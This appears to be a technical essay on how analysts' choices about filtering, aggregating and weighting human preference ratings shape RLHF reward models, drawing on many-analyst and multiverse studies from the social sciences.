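# Analyst Choices in Turning Human Preference Data into Reward Models

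## From human comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but developers cannot write down what makes it good, as with a kind tone or a clear explanation. First, a rater reads a prompt and two answers to it and marks the better one, producing a preference pair. Developers then fit a reward model to many such pairs. The reward model gives each answer a single score and is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

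Before raw ratings can train a reward model, somebody has to decide which ratings to discard, what to do when raters disagree, how to treat ties and which language model to start from. These decisions often have several defensible options, and each one that does is an analyst degree of freedom. A complete set of decisions, from raw ratings to result, is a specification. Two teams could apply different reasonable specifications to the same ratings and end up with reward models that rank answers differently. For example, one model might score words about freedom above words about love, while the other does the reverse. The teams' decisions would then have shaped the models' learned values, which are the systematic preferences in their scores. Those values would affect everyone who uses a policy trained with either model.

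### The pipeline in one project

In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran all three steps on a narrow task, summarising Reddit posts. For each post, they drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy and the post's author, and paid raters to compare them in pairs. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a layer that outputs one number, and trained the whole model to predict the rater's choice. Then the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

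The policy did not train on the score alone. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the post, y the summary, r the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the summary, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the model before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model has some claim to accuracy. The results explain why the method spread: raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large without human feedback.

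*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the same sequence as now standard. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the pairs. They still need labelled pairs, so analysts still have to make the decisions about the data.

### From scores to probabilities

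The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. A score gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%.

Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

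loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the two answers' scores differ by 1, the loss on the pair is 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the lower-scoring one. The average loss falls as the predicted percentages approach the frequencies in the data.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 5 to every score leaves the fit unchanged, as Liu and colleagues stress, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The size of the gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested that prediction at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models trained on helpfulness data alone predicted the frequencies very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data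 were slightly under-confident.

The loss takes one chosen and one rejected answer, so it cannot directly represent a tie, a rating of "slightly better", or a two-to-one split among three raters. The analyst has to convert these cases into chosen-rejected pairs, drop them, or change the loss.

### The decisions in order

**Which prompts to keep.** Bai and colleagues collected one set of comparisons in which raters picked the more helpful answer, and another in which raters tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful one. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Choosing the ratio of the two sets is therefore a decision about values, although the ratio affected larger reward models much less. Teams that buy data also face a cruder choice about what to keep. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes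 a typical contract of about $500,000 with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects teams to discard more of the early batches for poor quality.

**Which raters to keep.** OpenAI's team retained raters who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest performers. Anthropic's team did not screen on agreement at all. It looked at how well people wrote and how interesting their conversations with the model were, on the guess that such people would also judge well. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time in the OpenAI project and about 63% in Anthropic's. Part of that difference must come from the tasks, since a summary is easier to check than an open conversation. Part of it probably comes from selection: a rater who disagrees with the researchers for good reasons looks the same, in an agreement score, as a careless one. (OpenAI's researchers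 agreed with each other only 73% of the time.)

The aggregation rule turns several raters' judgments of one pair of answers into training labels. Suppose two raters find answer A slightly better and a third finds B slightly better. Majority vote labels A the winner and discards the third rater's judgment. If the analyst keeps every judgment, the pair enters training three times, twice with A preferred and once with B, and the best-fitting prediction is a 67% chance that A is preferred. OpenAI usually paid for only one label per pair, so there the label would depend on which rater happened to get the pair. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) scores a slight preference as −1 for A or +1 for B, averages the three most similar judgments and rounds to the nearest whole number. The average here is −1/3, which rounds to 0, so NVIDIA would drop the pair.

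**Ties and slight preferences.** Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available strength of preference, and treated the rest as equal. Stiennon and colleagues tested keeping low-confidence labels. These improved their reward model less than high-confidence labels did, but leaving them out made it worse. That result concerns accuracy on one task with one label per pair, and neither team examined how the choice affects learned values. Discarding preference strength also loses information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that if people strongly prefer A to C and only weakly prefer A to B, one can infer that they prefer B to C without asking.

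Most projects never explicitly decide how to weight raters. Bai and colleagues gave each comparison equal weight, so raters who completed more comparisons had more influence. When the team first reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Weighting each person equally would have been just as defensible and would have produced a different dataset. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, add that teams sometimes calibrate labels for each rater and do not always document how. They also ask whether a judgment on a healthcare question should count the same as one about food.

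**Whether to drop suspect labels.** An analyst who distrusts a label can keep it, delete it or flip it. Wang and colleagues deleted suspect labels from HelpSteer2-Preference. Three to five people rated each pair, and the team kept the three closest judgments. If those three spanned more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, the team dropped the whole pair, which removed 10% of tasks. The team then removed the pairs that averaged to zero, 22% of those left, and ended with 7,118 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from 0.489 in the raw data to 0.843 after the first filters and 0.878 at the end.

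Filters that select for agreement will produce agreement, so the last figure, 0.878, describes the filters at least as much as the raters, although Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of reliable data. Why the deleted raters disagreed matters more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the follow-up dataset, gives two possible reasons for a large spread, either that the task was too subjective or that some raters missed something important. Deletion makes sense when a rater missed something, but on a subjective task it removes exactly those pairs on which people want different things.

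A reward model starts from a language model, called the base model. OpenAI's team started from its own summariser. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the NVIDIA team tried several models and chose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct because it performed better. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick asked in 2023 how much the base model contributes on its own, and whether changing it could achieve what teams try to achieve with more data.

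The NVIDIA team also compared three losses on the same pairs. Besides the regular one it used a margin loss, −log σ(gap − m), and a scaled loss, −m log σ(gap), where m is 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly raters preferred the chosen answer. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the regular and margin losses tied at 91.5 overall. Underneath the tie, the regular loss scored 90.5 on safety and 97.9 on reasoning, and the margin loss 94.6 and 94.8. The learning rate differed too, and chance may account for some of the gap, but a headline score can clearly stay put while the profile beneath it moves. (The same group has since abandoned RewardBench as saturated and marred by artefacts.)

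The last choice is the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and the initial values of the new layer. Stiennon and colleagues found that both affect the result, so they trained with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the reward model that did best on validation data. They had removed the low-confidence labels from that data, which means they chose the seed by its performance on clear cases.

With only two defensible options at each of eight decisions, there are already 256 specifications.

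### What documented projects did

| Dataset | How raters answered | Raters per pair | Treatment of ties, slight preferences and disagreement | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, 64,832 pairs | 9-point confidence scale | Usually one | Low-confidence labels stay in training | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless, about 160,000 pairs | Choice with a strength of preference | One, the person in the conversation | Weakest preferences dropped; the rest binary, with equal weight | Bai and colleagues |
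| HelpSteer2-Preference, 7,118 pairs | Six strengths, no tie, plus "neither response is valid" | 3 to 5 | Mean of the three closest judgments; pair dropped if they spread too far or round to zero | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 40,476 pairs | Same scale | 3 to 5 | Same rule, but zero pairs are in the release and only left out of training | Wang and colleagues |
| PRISM, 68,371 scored answers | Slider from 1 to 100, number hidden | One | Left to the user; the team's own ranking of models uses a tie threshold of 5 points | Kirk and colleagues |

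PRISM differs from the other datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, gave them no guidelines on what a good answer is, and published a pseudonymous identifier with every score. Because scores can be converted into rankings but not recovered from them, almost every later decision stays open, including how many points apart two answers must be before one counts as better. The choice of raters affects the team's ranking of 21 language models. One model falls seven places if only participants from Asia are counted, and another rises seven places if only participants from Africa are counted. Kirk and colleagues warn that dividing the data in other ways may give different results.

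Researchers process even the same dataset in different ways. MultiPref holds 10,461 comparisons, each with judgments from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (2026) takes the majority label within each of the two groups and compares the groups. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) pools all four judgments into one fraction, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. If both crowdworkers choose A and both experts choose B, the first method treats the pair as a complete reversal between the groups, while the second labels it 0.5, the same as a pair that all four raters called a tie. The two papers have different aims and each rule suits its aim, but a reader who knew only that both "used MultiPref" would not know how much their inputs differed.

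### Task design and chance

Some influences on a reward model are not the analyst's choice because they are settled before any ratings are collected. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which forces raters to prefer one response. The NVIDIA team also barred ties so that raters would have to choose, but 22% of pairs still averaged to zero when the team combined the raters' scores.

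The candidate answers set a harder limit, because no aggregation rule or loss will recover a preference for traditional answers if no rater ever saw one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. People differed widely on two well-known dimensions, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. The models' English answers were mostly secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model had no traditional option or no survival-oriented option. The team then tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions, using an AI judge to supply the labels so that only the candidate answers varied. Models fine-tuned on ordinary candidates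 barely beat the originals, while those fine-tuned on sets of four answers that one model was prompted to write with diverse values won around 70 to 90% of comparisons.

The effect of an analysis rule can also depend on how the data were collected. Scale AI supplied three parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, in which judgments cluster at "better" on either side. Another vendor, Translated, supplied the multilingual part, in which judgments cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. In either case, dropping pairs rated zero very likely removes a larger share of the multilingual data, even though the same rule applies to every language.

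Chance also affects people's judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, but much of the apparent disagreement between people may reflect inconsistency in each person's own judgments. In response, the researchers chose to exclude 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or abnormal behaviour, and to test models only on pairs where somebody had rated one side "much better".

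Reward models also differ by chance, depending on which comparisons are in the training sample. Bai and colleagues split their data randomly into halves, trained a reward model on each, and trained a policy against one of them. For about the first 150,000 training samples, the two models' scores agreed on how much the policy was improving. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other did, and the gap grew with further optimization, although the raters and rules were the same for both halves. Any claim that a decision changed a reward model needs a baseline for how much such models differ by chance. This includes claims from a multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible specifications and reports the spread of results.

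### Human preference data in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically and use the result as the reward, which is called a verifiable reward. For other tasks, they may have another language model compare the responses, which is called AI feedback. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues argue that human judgments still matter for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as writing an engaging story. They observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

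AI feedback also requires these decisions. Someone has to choose the judging model, which has its own biases. GPT-4, which rated the answers in two widely used datasets, tends to favour its own answers. Someone also has to decide how to turn scores into pairs, and one common method pairs the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Teams that download a finished reward model instead of collecting data adopt all the choices another team made, usually without a record of them.

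Such records are scarce. Lambert's textbook reports that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series contains the largest recent releases of human preference data. Companies normally keep their instructions to raters private, and Lambert says the link from those instructions, through the data, to model behaviour is largely unaudited.

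Public preference data often already reflects some of these decisions. Anthropic's release omits the weakest preferences and does not identify raters, so outsiders cannot restore those preferences or reweight the raters. PRISM identifies raters but, as *Whose Gold?* notes, gives each conversation to one person, so there is no disagreement over a single pair to aggregate. The original HelpSteer2 ratings are averages. An outsider who wants to try a different aggregation rule has to start from MultiPref, the later HelpSteer preference files, or Community Alignment, which contain separate votes on the same pair. Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment with their study, and it has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

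## Studies of analyst choice in other sciences

Social scientists faced this problem before AI developers did. They also make a series of defensible decisions when they analyze raw data, and their readers usually see the result of only one such series. Over the past decade, they have developed two ways to find out how much these decisions matter. In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question with the same data. In a multiverse analysis, a single team repeats the analysis under many combinations of defensible decisions.

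### The garden of forking paths

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken took the phrase "garden of forking paths" from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. They use it to describe the many possible sequences of decisions between raw data and a result, of which the analyst follows only one. Their argument applies to honest researchers too. For example, a team might open a new batch of ratings, notice that one group of raters disagrees with everybody else, and drop that group. The team runs a single analysis and has a good reason for its decision, but with different ratings it might have dropped another group, or nobody, for equally good reasons.

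This undermines the usual measures of uncertainty. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Calculating a p-value this way assumes the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. If the data influenced the choice of analysis, the false positive rate can exceed 5%. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of a textbook on multiverse analysis, adds that analysts can see which assumptions favour their hypothesis, while readers see only the published estimates.

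### Twenty-nine teams and one question

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met over their careers, for a total of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

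The teams first worked alone. They then reviewed one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own. The final analyses still used 21 different sets of control variables, although the review should, if anything, have made them more alike. Every team accounted for the number of games, and 69% adjusted for the player's position. No other variable appeared in more than half of the analyses.

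The teams' results were odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The median was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin rating than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant effect against dark-skinned players, and the other nine found no significant effect.

That range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals reaching 11.47 and 78.66. The other 27 lay between 0.89 and 1.71. The split over significance is harder to dismiss. Two teams estimated the same odds ratio, 1.21, but one reported an interval of 1.20 to 1.21 and the other 0.97 to 1.46, which includes 1, meaning no difference. The first team had treated all the observations as independent, while the second had allowed for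 groups of related ones. Analysts of preference data face the same choice, because one rater often supplies hundreds of judgments.

Silberzahn and colleagues could not readily explain the variation by the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs or the ratings that other analysts gave their methods. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar project on brain imaging in 2020, and Breznau and colleagues ran one with 73 teams in 2022. According to *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the emerging consensus from such projects is that no two researchers use the same specification or get exactly the same result. Participants also underestimate how widely their colleagues' results will vary. So when analysts drawing up a list of defensible options alone leave out a specification because they think nobody would run it, they are probably wrong.

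### A hundred studies, at least five analysts each

The organisers of these projects may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement. To get a more representative picture, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) used a stratified random sample of articles from 62 journals, published between 2009 and 2018. It covered one claim from each of 100 studies whose data were available, excluding studies whose original result had failed an attempt to reproduce it. At least five analysts tested each claim on the original data. The analysts could read the original article but had to choose their own method and report one main result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses.

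Aczel and colleagues converted results where possible to Cohen's d to compare them. For two groups, Cohen's d is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. They counted two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05, and also tried a limit of 0.20.

| Comparison with the original study | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 34% of re-analyses |
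| Effect size within 0.20 | 57% of re-analyses |
| Every re-analysis within 0.05 | 5% of studies |
| Every re-analysis within 0.20 | 23% of studies |
| Same conclusion | 74% of re-analyses |
| No effect, or inconclusive | 24% of re-analyses |
| Effect in the opposite direction | 2% of re-analyses |
| All analysts reached the original conclusion | 34% of studies |
| More than 80% of analysts did | 39% of studies |
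| More than half of analysts did | 80% of studies |

Analysts often disagreed about how large an effect was, or whether the data established it, but they almost never found an effect in the opposite direction. Requiring all analysts to agree is a strict test, and it gets stricter with each analyst added. If each of five analysts independently had a 74% chance of confirming any claim, all five would confirm it only about 22% of the time. In fact, all five confirmed 34% of claims, which suggests that some claims are more robust than others.

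Nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every re-analysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. Claims based on larger samples did not hold up better. More data reduces sampling error but can't settle which of two defensible rules to apply, so there is little reason to expect that a bigger preference dataset would. Analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference. Among the analyses that other experts rated, those of high quality agreed with the original somewhat less often than those of medium quality, although this may be noise.

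The average effect was also smaller in the re-analyses, at 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the original researchers may have favoured large effects, the re-analysts may have favoured small ones, or both. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because each original claim rested on a statistically significant result.

Reading the original article may have made analysts more likely to use its method, while wanting to find something new may have made them less likely to. Some re-analyses may also have been worse than the originals. Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they analyse the data, to curb inflated effects. It would not remove the variation, because a preregistered analysis still uses only one of the possible approaches.

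### A multiverse, step by step

A multiverse analysis needs only one team and a computer, whereas a many-analyst study needs many willing experts, or AI agents, which can now stand in for them. Gelman helped introduce the multiverse method in 2016 and looks back on it in a recent paper, *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman). The method's first example was a re-analysis of a 2013 study of fertility, religion and politics. That study reported that single women were less religious on fertile days of their cycle than on other days, while women in relationships were more religious. The pattern appeared in two surveys, of 275 and 502 women, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.004 respectively. The study also reported a similar pattern in social attitudes and voting in the second survey.

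The re-analysis began with a list of decisions, with the alternatives taken where possible from the original researchers' earlier papers. Analysts could choose from five definitions of the fertile days, such as days 7 to 14 or days 9 to 17. They could predict a woman's next period in three ways, one of which needed a question that was only in the second survey. They could also divide women into single and attached in three ways. Women with irregular cycles could be kept or excluded by either of two measures, and women who were unsure of their dates could be kept or excluded.

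Multiplying the options gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations for the first survey and 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 for the second. In each survey, 60 combinations were inconsistent because they excluded women by one measure of cycle length and predicted the next period by the other. That left 120 and 210 datasets, and the team ran the original statistical test on each one.

In the first survey, only 7 of the 120 datasets gave a significant result for religion, and the published analysis was one of the seven. In the second survey, 42% of the datasets did. For the political questions in the second survey, the shares were 49% for social attitudes, 46% for voting, 57% for donations and 8% for economic attitudes, where the original study had not found an effect either.

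The last step was to find out which decisions changed the results. For social attitudes, it was mostly how the team classified women who chose the survey answer "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or an attached one. Nearly every specification gave a significant result when the team counted these women as single, but none did when it counted them as attached. A clearer question would have removed this decision and cut the multiverse to 40 and 70 datasets.

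Analysts of preference data face the same difficulty with a rating of "slightly better", which they can count as a preference or a tie. If a multiverse analysis showed that this decision affects the values a reward model learns, the remedy might be to ask raters a better question instead of refining the analyst's rule.

### Specification curves and the test of a whole curve

A grid of p-values becomes unreadable with thousands of results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed specification curve analysis in 2020. The analyst lists the justified specifications, plots their estimates from smallest to largest, and marks the options that produced each estimate beneath it. If the estimates at one end of the curve all share an option, the reader can see which decision is responsible.

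Their best-known example concerns a 2014 claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, use it to show the value and limits of the plot. Running 1,728 specifications showed that the claim depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers. But a plot of all 1,728 is illegible, and the published figure shows only 250, with 50 from the two ends of the curve and 200 drawn at random.

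Simonsohn and colleagues also proposed a permutation test of the whole curve. All 1,728 specifications use the same storms, so their results tend to be correlated, and an analyst can't treat them as separate pieces of evidence. In the test, the analyst randomly shuffles the femininity ratings among the storms, which breaks any real link between names and deaths, and then runs every specification on the shuffled data. Repeating this several hundred times shows what curves look like when there is no effect. The p-value for the whole curve is the share of shuffled datasets that give a result at least as strong as the real one, measured for example by the median estimate or the number of significant estimates.

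A small p-value makes it unlikely that chance produced the whole curve. It does not identify the right specification or show that the effect appears in most specifications. Rohrer and colleagues also mention doubts about whether testing the assumption of no effect in any specification tells researchers what they want to know.

### From regressions to machine learning

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, took the method into machine learning. Their models used US census data to predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. To measure fairness between racial groups, they computed two rates for each group, the share of insured people whom the model correctly identifies (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly counts as insured (the false positive rate, FPR). The fairness score is the larger of the two gaps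 between groups:

D = max(largest gap in TPR, largest gap in FPR)

A score of 0 means that the rates are equal in all groups, and 1 is the worst possible score.

Nine design decisions, such as whether to give the model a person's race and how to group ages, produced 61,440 combinations. The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1. Many models with similar predictive performance had very different fairness scores, much as the two NVIDIA reward models that tied on RewardBench differed in safety and reasoning.

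The most influential decision was how the team balanced the split between training and test data, which few people would connect with fairness. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation. Another 31.3% came from the interaction between that decision and the cutoff for turning a predicted probability into a yes or no. An analyst who varied one decision at a time would have missed this interaction.

Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. They could compare each racial group separately or compare the majority with everyone else, include or leave out small groups, and test on everybody or on a subset, such as the residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 ways to evaluate each model. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the standard evaluation and 0,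 the best possible score, on another.

Part of this spread probably comes from very small groups. The smallest made up about 0.01% of the data, and a rate based on a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. Simson and colleagues also advise strongly against leaving groups out, so the 28 evaluations are not equally defensible. The result is best read as a measure of how far an unscrupulous developer could improve a score without changing the model.

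Doing the same with reward models could take a lot of compute, since every specification may require a training run. In the study, however, random samples of 1% of the combinations, about 614 models, identified the most important decisions almost as well as the full set, although they were unreliable for ranking the minor ones.

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, re-analysed three published studies in computational social science. One had found that news outlets report more on China in countries that trade more with it. The estimates from 144 specifications were all positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original. Another study, of friendships among schoolchildren, had found that helpful children have more friends and that children befriend those who are about as helpful as themselves. The first finding held in nearly all of 324 specifications,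 but the second was significant in only 47 of them.

The third multiverse, with 960 specifications, is the closest to work on preference data, because language models supplied some of the labels. The original study used a language model to find sentences in which German politicians express warmth and concern for others, and concluded that politicians from left-leaning parties do so more. Linde and colleagues varied the labelling model, the prompt, the training data, the sample of sentences and the statistical model. Most estimates were in the same direction as the original, but two of the language models, Gemma3 and LLaMA3, gave consistently much lower estimates than the other methods.

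Some models also failed to label many of the sentences. One, Teuken, gave no usable answer for more than half, and the failures were unevenly spread across the parties, so they could bias the comparison. The same could happen when a language model judges pairs of answers for a reward model. If it fails more often on some kinds of prompt and the analyst drops those pairs, the remaining data will unintentionally underrepresent those prompts.

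### When specifications answer different questions

The most serious criticism of both methods is that the specifications they compare may have different estimands (the exact quantities that analyses are meant to estimate). If two specifications have different estimands, a difference between their results need not reflect any uncertainty.

Two sociologists raised this objection to the red-card study in 2021. In their reading of the teams' reports, the teams interpreted the question in at least four ways. Some compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players received red cards. Most looked for discrimination, meaning a difference that remains after the analyst accounts for matters such as playing position. Others looked for the best predictors of red cards, and still others deliberately tried unusual techniques.

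The sociologists then settled on discrimination as the question and ran 486 regressions with different reasonable controls. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, but the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Without the teams' two extreme estimates, their standard deviation falls to about 0.18, so a clear question still cut the spread by about two thirds.

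It had much less effect on whether results were significant. Of the 486 regressions, 68% gave a significant result, almost the same as the 69% of teams that found one. Consistent results can still be wrong. The sociologists suspect that the effect would disappear if the data included details such as the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch.

Rohrer and colleagues accept the objection when a study aims to answer a question about the world. But when it aims to find out what researchers do with a vague question, they argue that differences in estimands are part of the finding, because choosing an estimand is itself an analyst degree of freedom.

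Both points apply to reward models. An analyst who takes the majority label is estimating which answer most raters prefer, while one who keeps every judgment is estimating how likely a randomly chosen judgment is to favour each answer. The resulting reward models can differ without either being wrong, and calling the difference noise would be misleading. But developers rarely state which quantity they want, so users are still affected by a choice that nobody has defended.

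### Weak specifications and what to count

A multiverse can also mislead if it contains many poor specifications. In 2025, Ganslmeier and Vlandas published one for political science with 3.6 billion specifications. They counted how many estimates were significant, and in which direction, and concluded that results in the field lack robustness. Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were poorly justified and that some violated the assumptions of their statistical methods. After removing most of these, Auspurg found more stable estimates. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that their method lets researchers see which assumptions and decisions matter most.

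In discussing the dispute, Linde and colleagues distinguish two ways of reading a multiverse. Readers can simply count the estimates, as the original study did in its conclusion, or they can examine which decisions led to which estimates. Linde and colleagues note that the reply comes much closer to the second approach, which most scholars prefer, although the original study also examined the sources of variation in a supplementary analysis. The second approach also handles weak specifications better, because readers who reject an option can set aside the results that depend on it.

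Padding can just as easily make a result look solid. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde and colleagues imagine an analyst who removes a single value near the average from a dataset of a billion observations, then repeats this a million times with different values. The million results would be practically identical and would reveal nothing about the decisions that matter.

One proposed safeguard is to sort the options for each decision before running any analysis. Options that measure the same thing equally well go into one multiverse, clearly worse options are dropped, and options with different estimands go into separate analyses. Rohrer and colleagues doubt that this will settle many arguments, because researchers often don't know whether two options are equivalent and could pick the answer that supports their result. Their example is teenagers' use of digital technology. One team ran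 a specification curve analysis and found at most a small association with well-being. Another team used the same three datasets with its own set of specifications and found a substantial harmful association between social media and girls' well-being. Linde and colleagues recommend that independent experts approve the list of specifications in advance in computational social science, which would at least stop analysts from choosing specifications by their results.

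### Why the share of specifications is not a probability

The share of specifications that agree depends on how many options the analyst listed under each decision, so 90% agreement does not mean the result is 90% likely to be true. Researchers who study these plots call this misreading the illusion of probability. In the fertility example, 49% of specifications gave a significant result for social attitudes. If the team had added a fourth way of classifying relationships, almost identical to the first, the share would have risen to about 60% without any new evidence.

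The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible, however rare the result is. Rohrer and colleagues observe that this is logically sound only if every specification is justified, and that most readers and authors find it unattractive because it allows so few firm conclusions.

Gelman has used the method to show that a published finding was fragile, Rohrer has used it to show that birth order makes almost no difference to a range of personality traits, and Hullman has built software that helps readers explore the results. All three still recommend it as a way to think about the analyses a researcher could have run, but urge people not to take it too seriously. They compare it to the textbook formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n the sample size. The formula ignores measurement error and people who do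 not respond, so it usually understates the uncertainty, but it is a useful baseline.

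## What the mathematics implies for pooling, weighting and ties

A multiverse analysis can test whether a decision matters, but for some decisions about preference data, a little algebra is enough to show that they can. Pooling raters' judgments instead of taking a vote, giving some raters less weight, and dropping ties can each change which answer a reward model scores highest. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't prevent this, as an example with ten raters shows.

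### Ten raters and three answers

Suppose ten raters compare every pair among three answers to one prompt. Six rank A over B over C, and the other four rank B over C over A.

| Pair | Judgments | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 for A, 4 for B | A |
| A and C | 6 for A, 4 for C | A |
| B and C | 10 for B, 0 for C | B |

An analyst who pools the judgments trains on all thirty. B has 14 wins, A has 12 and C has 4, and the fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B highest. An analyst who first takes a majority vote on each pair trains on three labels (A over B, A over C, B over C), and A ranks highest. Neither result would change with ten million raters in the same proportions.

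The pooled result looks odd because it ranks B above A, although six of the ten raters prefer A to B. If C's score is set at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. These scores predict that 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% did. They also predict 78% for A over C, whereas 60% chose A, and 82% for B over C, whereas everybody chose B. No three scores can reproduce all three percentages. B does so much better than A against C that the best fit has to place B higher, even though this makes the prediction for A against B wrong.

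### Why the pooled fit counts wins

Let n be the number of raters who judge each pair. If an analyst raises one answer's score slightly, the total loss changes at a rate equal to the wins the model predicts for that answer minus the wins it actually has. At the best fit this rate is zero, so for every answer i

n × Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = wins of i

where the sum runs over the other answers. Now define one function for all three answers:

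f(t) = σ(t − r_A) + σ(t − r_B) + σ(t − r_C)

When t equals an answer's own score, one of the three terms in f(t) compares the answer with itself and equals ½, so f(rᵢ) = ½ + (wins of i)/n. In the example, f is 1.9 at B's score, 1.7 at A's and 0.9 at C's. Since f increases with t, an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

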